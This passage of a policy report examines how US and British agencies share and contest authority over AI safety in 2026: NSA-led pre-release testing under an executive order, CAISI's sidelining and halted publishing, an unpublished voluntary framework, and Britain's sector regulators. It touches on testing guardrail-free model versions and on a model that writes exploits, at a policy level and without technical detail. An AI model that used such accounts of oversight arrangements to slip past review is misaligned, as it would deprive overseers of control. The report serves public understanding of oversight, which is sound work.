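# Overlapping Government Authority over AI Safety in the United States, Britain, the European Union and India

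## What does it mean for several agencies to claim AI safety?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or through behavior their developers neither wanted nor foresaw. Governments take part by testing models, writing standards, enforcing laws, controlling exports and deciding what to buy. In the United States, Britain, the European Union and India, this work is divided among several agencies, including intelligence services, standards bodies, trade departments and consumer regulators, and sometimes two of them are responsible for the same part.

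Shared authority is normal in government. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of how US agencies make policy together, cites a count in which the average law delegates to almost three executive agencies. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, found that fifteen federal agencies had a part in food safety alone. The important question for AI is what effects shared authority has had. It may have left some risks uncovered, subjected companies to incompatible orders, or let them choose the most lenient regulator. It may also have helped when one agency noticed what another had missed.

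### One model and the agencies around it

In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find vulnerabilities that had sat in software for decades and write working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Such a model can help a bank fix its systems or help a criminal break into them. According to TechRadar's *New Trump executive order requests AI companies 'voluntarily' allow the White House*, the model was the likely reason for the Trump administration's new interest in testing.

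Several agencies may take part in pre-release testing, which means examining such a model before the public can use it. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave three departments sixty days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. They were the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying service; and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The section lists the Commerce Department only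 among the offices to consult, although Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own model-testing centre. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the NSA director decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting the others. That makes the NSA the lead agency here, meaning the one with the final say on a matter that several share. A company that takes part gives the government thirty days with the model before other trusted partners receive it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

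Setting standards differs from testing an individual developer's model because a standard describes what a good test or a secure release looks like for every developer. NIST sets standards in the United States, and most of them are voluntary. The Commerce Department also has the power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require a licence before sensitive technology leaves the country. It might choose not to use that power on a particular model.

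Any department can also decline to buy a model, and a refusal from a customer as large as the Department of War hurts the developer without banning the model. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* lists procurement, along with cybersecurity, national security and infrastructure policy, among the main tools the administration uses to govern AI in place of a dedicated regulator.

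Other agencies act only after something has gone wrong. The Justice Department can prosecute people who use the model to hack, and Trump told the Attorney General to make enforcement a priority (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could sue the company if it misled customers about safety. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, can bring these agencies together but cannot prosecute anybody.

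### Statute, executive order and access

These agencies do not hold their powers on the same terms, and much of what happened in 2026 turned on the difference.

The firmest basis for a claim of authority is a statute. A legislature can oblige companies to do things, courts will enforce the obligation, and it lasts until the legislature repeals it. Statutes also create most US agencies, as Gersen (2011) notes in *Designing Agencies*. But an agency may claim more or less power than the law gives it, and one with a statute behind it may still decline to act. Gersen recalls that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it had no authority over greenhouse gases, in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2007, and that the Food and Drug Administration denied for years that it could regulate tobacco before it claimed that it could.

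An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds officials, but it cannot create new duties for companies without a statute behind it, and any later president can revoke it. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* reports that the June order bars agencies from using the testing framework to set up licensing, permits or preclearance. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, but the order gave the agency no power to require it. The official did not say which companies were taking part. The White House had finalised the framework by early August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, but had still not published it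 in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Britain and India have no exact equivalent of the executive order, but ministers there can set up a body or publish guidelines without an act of parliament. A body set up this way has a similar weakness, because it can only advise companies or invite them to take part, and a later minister can close it.

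The third basis is access to the head of government. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump backed away from an expected version of the order in May 2026 over worries about regulation, then signed one in June. For some weeks, the duties of several departments depended on his view. An adviser who can change that view has power over AI safety even if no law mentions the adviser's office. This power is hard to document because the evidence is usually press reporting, and it can end with a resignation.

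This report treats the EU as one government with two layers, although it is a union of states with their own governments, because both layers apply a single law on AI, the AI Act. The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, and a market surveillance authority in each member state checks the AI systems on its own market. A dispute between the Office and a national authority is about who does which part of the work under that law, much like a dispute between the US Treasury and the NSA over a benchmark. US states write their own AI laws, so a conflict between a Californian statute and a federal policy is a conflict between lawmakers. This report covers such conflicts only in passing.

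### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has standard definitions for three words that people often use interchangeably. In GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), fragmentation means that more than one agency, or more than one part of an agency, works in the same broad area of national need and service could be improved. Overlap means that agencies have similar goals, pursue similar activities or target similar beneficiaries. Duplication, the narrowest term, means that two or more agencies do the same thing, or provide the same service, for the same people.

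GAO wrote its definitions of fragmentation, overlap and duplication with spending programmes in mind, so they need some adjusting for regulators, who deal with companies more than with beneficiaries. Fragmentation here means that responsibility for one policy goal is divided among several agencies, whether or not their powers overlap. Overlap means that two or more agencies have authority over the same activity or the same company. In the example, NIST's standards and the Commerce Department's export licences are fragmentation. The NSA and CISA share the job of building the benchmark, which is overlap. If each then ran the same hacking test on the same model, that would be duplication. The adjusted definitions also leave out GAO's clause about room for improvement, because it judges an arrangement as part of defining it. GAO warns that its definitions show neither the cause of an arrangement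 nor whether its results are good or bad.

Counting the agencies that work on AI safety settles very little, because the total depends on how that work is defined. In 2012 GAO found 209 federal programmes for science and mathematics education in thirteen agencies; a year later a White House committee, using a different definition of a programme, found 252 in eleven. Agencies may coordinate closely or not at all, whether or not their remits overlap. Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, treat coordination and overlap as separate dimensions and argue that confusing them did harm when Congress restructured bank supervision.

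Freeman and Rossi dislike the word "redundancy" for similar reasons and prefer "shared regulatory space", which they sort by the kind of cooperation it requires. Some agencies have essentially the same function, as the Justice Department and the FTC do in antitrust. Others do similar work on different things, as when one agency regulates most food and another regulates meat and poultry. Agencies with quite different missions may have to cooperate on one task, as park managers and border police do along the Mexican border. Cooperation is hardest when every agency must agree, as with a power line across federal land, because any of them can veto the project. Under the June order, the NSA director must consult other officials about a model, but none of them can block the decision.

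### Why legislatures share authority

Freeman and Rossi collect several explanations for why lawmakers would deliberately give agencies overlapping authority. Congressional committees want the agencies they oversee to have a role in any new programme, and when several agencies share a job, members can take credit for the successes and blame someone else's agency for the failures. Congress may also divide authority so that a president can't easily control it. The more flattering explanations are that lawmakers want several kinds of expertise, or want to make a regulator harder for an industry to capture.

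Freeman and Rossi's most developed explanation for shared authority, taken from earlier political scientists, is bargaining. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president must agree on who will set vehicle emission rules, but differ on how clean the air should be and how far to protect established carmakers. An environmental agency acting alone would choose a rule that at least one of the three likes less than doing nothing. A transport agency acting alone would do the same in the other direction. Two agencies that must agree will probably choose something in between, so a law that names both can pass where a law that names only one would fail. This explains why sharing authority can be rational for the people who vote for it, but Freeman and Rossi note that it doesn't show the resulting rule is any good.

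Agencies sometimes share authority by accident, as laws accumulate. When the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act in 2007 as covering greenhouse gases, it created a possible overlap between the EPA's emission rules and another agency's fuel-economy rules that the law's drafters had arguably not foreseen. Most of the American overlap on AI is probably accidental too, since Congress wrote the export, hacking and consumer-protection statutes before anyone was worried about frontier models. The EU's division is more deliberate, because its lawmakers wrote both layers into one act. The origin of shared authority affects later reform, because lawmakers who divided it to protect their committees will resist attempts to simplify the arrangement, while those who did so by accident may welcome them.

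Jacob Gersen, another law professor, asks in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2014) whether each agency in a field of policy has exclusive authority over its part, and whether the parts together cover the whole field.

| | Each part has one agency | Agencies share some parts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole field has an owner | Clear lines, nothing left out | Overlap, nothing left out |
| Some of the field has no owner | Clear lines and a hole | Overlap and a hole |

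Agencies' authority can overlap on some parts of a subject while other parts go uncovered. Gersen calls such a gap "underlap" and observes that uncertainty about whether two agencies both have authority is closely related to uncertainty about whether either does. Congress might leave authority unclear on purpose so that agencies develop expertise in competing for it. But agencies do not always compete. Gersen notes that when two agencies can enforce a rule and enforcement is expensive, each may hold back and hope that the other will pay for it.

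### Evidence for each outcome

A gap is a risk that no agency has the power, duty and staff to deal with. Showing that one exists requires identifying a specific risk and what each agency lacked to deal with it. If an agency had all three and still did nothing, it failed, but there was no gap. One way to check whether having several agencies caused a gap is to merge them on paper, keeping their combined powers and staff the same. If the risk is still uncovered, a law or a budget is missing, and a single regulator would have had the same gap. For instance, if the company in the example refuses to hand over its model, nothing in the June order lets the NSA or anyone else insist, and a merger would not change that. A merger could help with some recreational boating equipment, however. GAO found it unclear whether the Coast Guard or the Consumer Product Safety Commission should regulate it, and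 warned that unsafe products might escape regulation. A single agency with both responsibilities would not have that boundary, though GAO was describing a danger and did not report a product that both agencies had missed.

Two agencies make contradictory demands when a company cannot obey both. Proving this requires two texts, in force at the same time for the same company, where complying with one violates the other. For example, a company could not obey both agencies if a securities regulator ordered it to tell investors about a dangerous capability and an intelligence agency classified the same finding. Much of what businesses call conflicting regulation is milder. Two forms that require the same data, or a strict deadline beside a loose one, cost money, but a company can fill in both forms and meet the earlier date. Two agencies can also disagree publicly about what a law means when neither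 has yet issued an order.

Forum shopping happens when a company steers its case to the agency it expects to treat it best. Freeman and Rossi call this "arbitrage" and give the example of large banks after the 2008 financial crisis, whose appeals to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve appear to have weakened a third regulator, the one that insures deposits. Their source is a magazine article, which is typical because companies seldom record that they sought a lenient regulator. A convincing case needs a real choice between agencies, a difference in how they would have treated the company, and some evidence that the company chose because of that difference. Lobbying one agency hard is not enough, and neither is taking a hacking model to the NSA because the NSA knows the most about hacking.

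Useful redundancy means that a second agency catches an error or acts on a risk that the first one missed. In an imagined example from Freeman and Rossi, the bureau responsible for drilling safety fails to enforce its rules on an oil rig, and a Coast Guard inspector finds the violation. The first agency must have had a chance to catch the problem and missed it, and the second must have found it without being told. If two agencies test a model and agree, the second test may have confirmed the result or wasted time, and the agreement alone doesn't show which. Testimony from the agencies themselves is even weaker evidence. Officials told GAO that it helped to have both the road-safety and the consumer-product regulators cover infant carriers that parents also use in cars. That is plausible, but the officials were judging the value of their own work.

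## Who tests frontier models for the US government?

For two and a half years, one small office in the Commerce Department was mainly responsible for testing frontier models for the US government. By the end of 2026, the director of the NSA had the power to decide which models needed special review. The Commerce office still existed but no longer published its findings, and a new task force under the director of national intelligence was supposed to coordinate federal work on AI. These changes came through executive orders, a presidential memorandum, unexplained instructions to staff and a post on social media, and Congress had settled none of them by statute.

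### The Commerce Department's testers

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Joe Biden's instructions (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute was part of NIST and had no power to require companies to provide models. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for informing the public about the tests, and that some frontier companies had not signed one. The institute also formed a taskforce called TRAINS with officials from several other departments, according to ExecutiveGov.

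Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but his administration kept the institute and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but in the same statement he gave CAISI the task of evaluating commercial AI systems and keeping them secure. CAISI has since published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025, and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026.

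Four days later CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and related research. The government had also renegotiated the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. *US to evaluate upcoming models* adds that the companies agreed to supply versions with few or no guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. These versions let testers find out what a model could do for someone who got past its guardrails, whereas tests of the public version mostly show how well the refusals work.

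The announcement disappeared from NIST's website within days. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that CAISI staff were told to take the page down but not why. Testing seems to have continued. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two people familiar with the centre who said it was still testing frontier models and doing research.

### Spies or civilians

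By then the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, had proposed a large AI evaluation centre that would rival CAISI. It would sit inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the official who oversees the US spy agencies. The argument for the centre began with Anthropic's Mythos model, which according to The Next Web had discovered more than 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that nobody had yet had a chance to fix). National security officials argued that intelligence agencies, not a civilian standards body, should evaluate a model with such abilities before its release.

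There is something to this. To judge whether a model's hacking is dangerous, a tester needs to know what skilled attackers can already do, and governments keep much of that secret. The NSA also has one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent, according to a guide by an organisation that places experts in federal offices, Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

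Commerce officials replied that companies were handing over models voluntarily and would stop if the models went to spies. They also said that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. They argued that a civilian tester could keep the industry's trust and still give the government an early look at new models. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight, later said that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

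Companies have not withdrawn from testing so far. In August the large developers who met officials at the White House agreed to a voluntary testing framework in which the NSA has a key role. But this is weak evidence against Commerce's prediction, because every developer had seen the government use export controls in June to take two Anthropic models off the market. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that the labs probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Cooperation under such pressure is different from the trust that Commerce wanted to protect.

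The case for the intelligence agencies is weaker for biological risks, which CAISI's mandate also covered. Mythos raised alarm about hacking, and skill at breaking into computers doesn't help anybody judge whether a model could assist in making a pathogen. For that expertise, Horizon points to the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, which have classified facilities and long experience with chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as possible evaluators of those risks, so it was uncertain well before Mythos whether CAISI would keep the work.

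Some White House aides wanted neither tester, arguing that any regulation would slow American companies down. Their allies in Silicon Valley lobbied against an order that Trump was due to sign on May 21. The draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government. Trump cancelled the ceremony, saying he worried that the order could weaken America's lead. Twelve days later he signed a different order, under which other agencies only had to consult CAISI's parent agency.

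Cairncross did not get the proposed centre either. His office had reportedly led much of the drafting, but the order gave the leading roles to the NSA and CISA, and also to the Treasury, which had done little on AI policy before Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. By mid-June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and allies in the White House thought Cairncross had been too slow.

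### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The third section of Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, describes a process that begins with a test and ends with a small group of outside organisations receiving a model early.

The first step is to set the classified hacking benchmark and the threshold for a "covered frontier model", both due by August 1. The White House text lists the Treasury, the NSA and CISA side by side as responsible for both. The Congressional Research Service's summary describes the NSA as leading work on the benchmark and the Treasury as leading work on the voluntary framework for companies. All three agencies had to consult the National Cyber Director (acting for the White House chief of staff), the president's science adviser and the director of NIST.

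A developer can then ask whether a model it is still building would cross the threshold. Before deciding, the director of the NSA must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other officials from the Department of War. The order does not require the director to consult NIST at this stage, so the government's civilian testers had a formal chance to comment on the benchmark's design but have none when the NSA applies it to a particular model.

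The thirty-day window for a covered model comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", so the public might wait much longer than thirty days. Press accounts often describe the window instead as the thirty days before public release. The order protects the developer's confidential information and intellectual property during the review and sets no penalty for a developer who declines to take part.

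The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together to give defenders a head start. If a model can find a flaw in the software that runs a water utility, the utility should be able to find and repair it before an attacker gets the model. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury had thirty days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings and decide which repairs to distribute first.

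The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically asked for any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. According to Horizon, CISA was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff in a year.

### A memorandum and a halt to publishing

On June 5 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the government's own use of AI for national security. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also gives the NSA another route to frontier models. According to Horizon, the agency's AI Security Center is to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include joint exercises in attacking a model to find its weaknesses, help with vetting employees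 and better protection for data centres. The memorandum gives the Energy Department several assignments, including a "test range" for national security uses of AI. It doesn't mention the Commerce Department.

The NSA is part of the Department of War, which is also a large customer for the models. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum. One part of the department wants these models quickly while another judges how dangerous they are. Commerce has a similar problem, since its main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department for that reason.

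Four days after the memorandum, The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, describes the instruction as a pause while the government put the June order into effect.

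One protest came from Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president. In a letter of June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supported the NSA's role and praised its expertise, but asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA's and to publish as much of it as possible. He argued for openness mainly on the grounds of competition. He said that published results help American researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models they might otherwise have adopted.

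The pause outlasted the reason officials gave for it. The White House said in early August that the framework was complete, and members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. In November the centre was still not publishing, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Some of CAISI's findings may well need to stay secret, such as a working method for breaking into a hospital's network. That would justify removing details from a report, but it doesn't explain why the centre published nothing.

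CAISI's unpublished tests also had little influence on the June export controls that took Anthropic's new model off the market, according to Transformer. The centre appears to have tested the model a few days before the controls took effect, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle among people the president listens to, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

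### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House announced that the framework due on August 1 was done. It refused to disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, Constantin (2026) reported on August 3 in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The next day, officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The text may not have been final by then, because Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes the companies as reviewing a current draft. CBS News later reported that the framework was completed in August.

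Most of what is known comes from people who attended the briefing or spoke to those who did. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, not early in training. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees face limits on using it. If so, the review would also restrict a company's use of its model before release, which earlier proposals for overseeing AI often left unrestricted.

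According to Nolan, a mixed group of administration officials runs the reviews, rather than a single agency. The order let the NSA's director decide which models are covered but did not settle who would examine them. DiMolfetta reported in late August that the NSA had a key role in the programme. CAISI's role is less clear, and no published document settles it. Transformer wrote in July that the centre would reportedly play a "crucial" part, but that is hard to reconcile with its place in the order.

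The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although the June order made no such exception. The exclusion covers the Chinese models that most worry US policymakers, from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A voluntary review would probably have little effect on those companies. American developers of open models are unsure how the exclusion will affect them. They may face fewer delays than OpenAI or Anthropic, but some fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

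Critics on both sides of the debate over regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both complaints could be valid, since companies may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review and outsiders have no way to check whether it works.

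De Mooy accepts that some review before release is reasonable, and argues that officials could make it fair by publishing the abilities that trigger a review while keeping the test questions classified. A developer would then know before training ended whether to expect one. Export-control rules have long taken a similar approach, publishing the performance figures above which a chip or an encryption product needs attention while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret.

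De Mooy also proposes that a model's release should go ahead when the thirty days run out unless officials name a legal power to stop it. In June and July, the government held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 under an informal version of the process, with a two-week limited rollout, and outsiders could not tell when the review period had started or what would justify extending it. Roughly a hundred organisations already have early access to restricted models, but De Mooy could find no published criteria for choosing those organisations. Developers have no stated route of appeal.

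### CAISI's directors and its money

CAISI had two directors while the White House was deciding what the centre was for. In April 2026 the administration picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, then removed Burns after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The Associated Press says Burns was fired, although Mitchell's story on the change of plan withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI altogether. Chris Fall took over in April, approved the May agreements, and spent part of June in technical meetings with Anthropic.

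Fall resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* reported. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, a former Purdue University engineering dean who had become director of NIST on June 30, also became acting director of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but still had not done so in November. The arrangement keeps a senior official responsible for CAISI, but he also has the rest of NIST to run.

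CAISI receives $10 million a year through the regular budget, which is the figure the Associated Press gives. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 also includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. One of the bills before Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million.

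The same difference explains why two comparisons with Britain seem inconsistent. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's budget. Eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two estimates of the British budget are close. Transformer also says the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. By either budget estimate, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spends far less on its civilian testers than Britain does.

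Money would not have settled the dispute over who should do the testing, however. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. But the centre has no legal right to see a model, and no other agency or company has to act on its findings.

### The Super Intelligence Force

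On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House presented a voluntary accord with the industry the same day. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies promised to police themselves, but by November the administration had not said how it would check that they did.

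CAISI's name also changed, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new abbreviation is easy to misread as the old one. The renaming gave the centre no new powers. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an old web page with a new title, still lists testing and evaluation among the agency's activities.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job is to coordinate the federal effort on AI and consult companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as its co-leader. Members include the vice president, the secretaries of the Treasury and of War,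 Sacks, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Neither report names anyone from Commerce or the National Cyber Director's office, though their lists may be incomplete.

The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility for them. The report would be due at the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Clayton's appointment gave the intelligence director a leading role in AI policy, as Cairncross's plan would have done in the spring, but as a coordinator. The announcement did not move model testing into Clayton's office.

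In early November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story cited two anonymous former officials and did not name the office. CAISSI formally remained part of the Commerce Department. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress a finding that embarrassed a favoured company. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money, both of which it needed. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

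The table sets out who held each function in December 2026, so far as official documents and press reports show.

| Function | Who held it | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the classified hacking benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Executive Order 14409 |
| Deciding which models are "covered" | Director of the NSA | Executive Order 14409 |
| Reviewing models that companies submit | A group of officials, with a key role for the NSA | Unpublished voluntary framework |
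| Testing models under agreements with developers | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements |
| Publishing test results | Nobody regularly; CAISSI had stopped | Instruction to CAISI in June 2026 |
| Coordinating repairs to software flaws | Treasury, through the clearinghouse | Executive Order 14409 |
| Helping developers secure their models | NSA's AI Security Center, with other security agencies | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 |
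| Coordinating the federal effort on AI | Super Intelligence Force, under Clayton | Presidential announcement |

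## Who oversees AI in Britain without an AI law?

Britain has no general statute on AI. Its approach dates from March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles: AI systems should be safe and secure, their makers and users should be suitably open about how they work, the systems should treat people fairly, somebody should be accountable for them, and people should be able to contest a harmful decision. Existing regulators would apply these principles in their own fields, using the laws they already enforced. For example, the medicines regulator would decide what safety meant for diagnostic software, and the financial regulator would decide what fairness meant for a bank's lending model. The government thought that regulators who knew a field would judge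 its risks better than a new general AI regulator.

In the white paper, the government recognised that some risks might fall outside every regulator's field. It proposed a central government team to keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for gaps and tell ministers whether the approach was working. It also expected to give regulators a statutory duty to have "due regard" to the principles, after a trial period without one.

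The government set up a central team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology but gave it no authority over any regulator. In *Governance of AI* (2024), the House of Commons science committee warned that regulators' remits would sometimes overlap, and that companies, consumers and the regulators themselves might not know who was responsible. Two years later, still no single body coordinated the regulation of AI, according to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. By then Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, had abolished the department in his first week. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the departments that took over its work but does not name the central team.

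The duty on regulators never became law. In February 2024 the government decided to go without it for the time being and asked regulators to publish their plans for AI instead. Sunak lost the election that July. Regulators did gain a new duty to consider economic growth. At a hearing in February 2026, members of the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked how the data protection and communications regulators would balance that duty against protecting people from AI (transcript published as *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026).

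### The claimants and their powers

According to Computer Weekly, at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none deals only with AI. The table covers the main ones and two government bodies that advise and test but do not regulate.

| Body | Its part of AI safety | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models and studies their risks | None |
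| National Cyber Security Centre | Advises on defending computer systems and helps after attacks | Cannot fine a company for ignoring its advice |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Any AI that handles personal data | Can order changes and fine up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | AI within online services, broadcasting and telecoms | Under the Online Safety Act, can fine up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
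| Competition and Markets Authority | Competition between AI companies, and misleading sales | Can fine up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Financial Conduct Authority | AI that financial firms use | Authorises firms, and can fine or ban them |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Software that counts as a medical device | Can order an unsafe device off the market |

Most of these powers apply to uses of AI, and few cover the underlying model. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the human rights committee in February that Ofcom's powers worked "at the deployment and use-case level". Some new products, such as chatbots and image generators, did not fall squarely within its online safety remit. The ICO's remit starts earlier, with the personal data that developers use to train models. However, its witness, William Malcolm, said it had no veto over new products. Companies must consult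 it before some high-risk uses of data, but it has no system of prior approval.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which nobody in a developed country would sell without a specialist regulator. Medical software is the kind of AI that Britain regulates most like medicines, since independent bodies must check higher-risk devices before they go on sale. A general-purpose chatbot does not go through that check unless its maker presents it as a medical device.

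The science department did not regulate companies itself, but it brought most of the government's AI policy together. Burnham's reorganisation divided that policy among three departments. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the UK AI Security Institute. The business department would oversee the adoption of AI and frontier technologies, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). The culture department gained sole oversight of Ofcom, which it had shared with the science department, and a government unit that builds AI tools.

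Ministers said the change would make technology part of every department's work. Ball thought it might spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to control, and could not tell how much of it the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee. A consultant who worked closely with the government told Ball that he did not expect to get any work done before September or October. By late September Narayan was writing to MPs on Cabinet Office letterhead, so at least the minister, the strategy and the Institute were in one department. At the end of November the Institute's website still described it as part of the abolished department.

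### The UK AI Security Institute

The Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million, and Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of his November summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park. Its job was to test advanced models, research their dangers and tell ministers what it found. The government said from the start that the Institute was not a regulator. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it more on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons.

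The Institute already has several times CAISI's budget and staff, and it may soon have more to spend. The government's latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Both sums also have to fund work outside the Institute.

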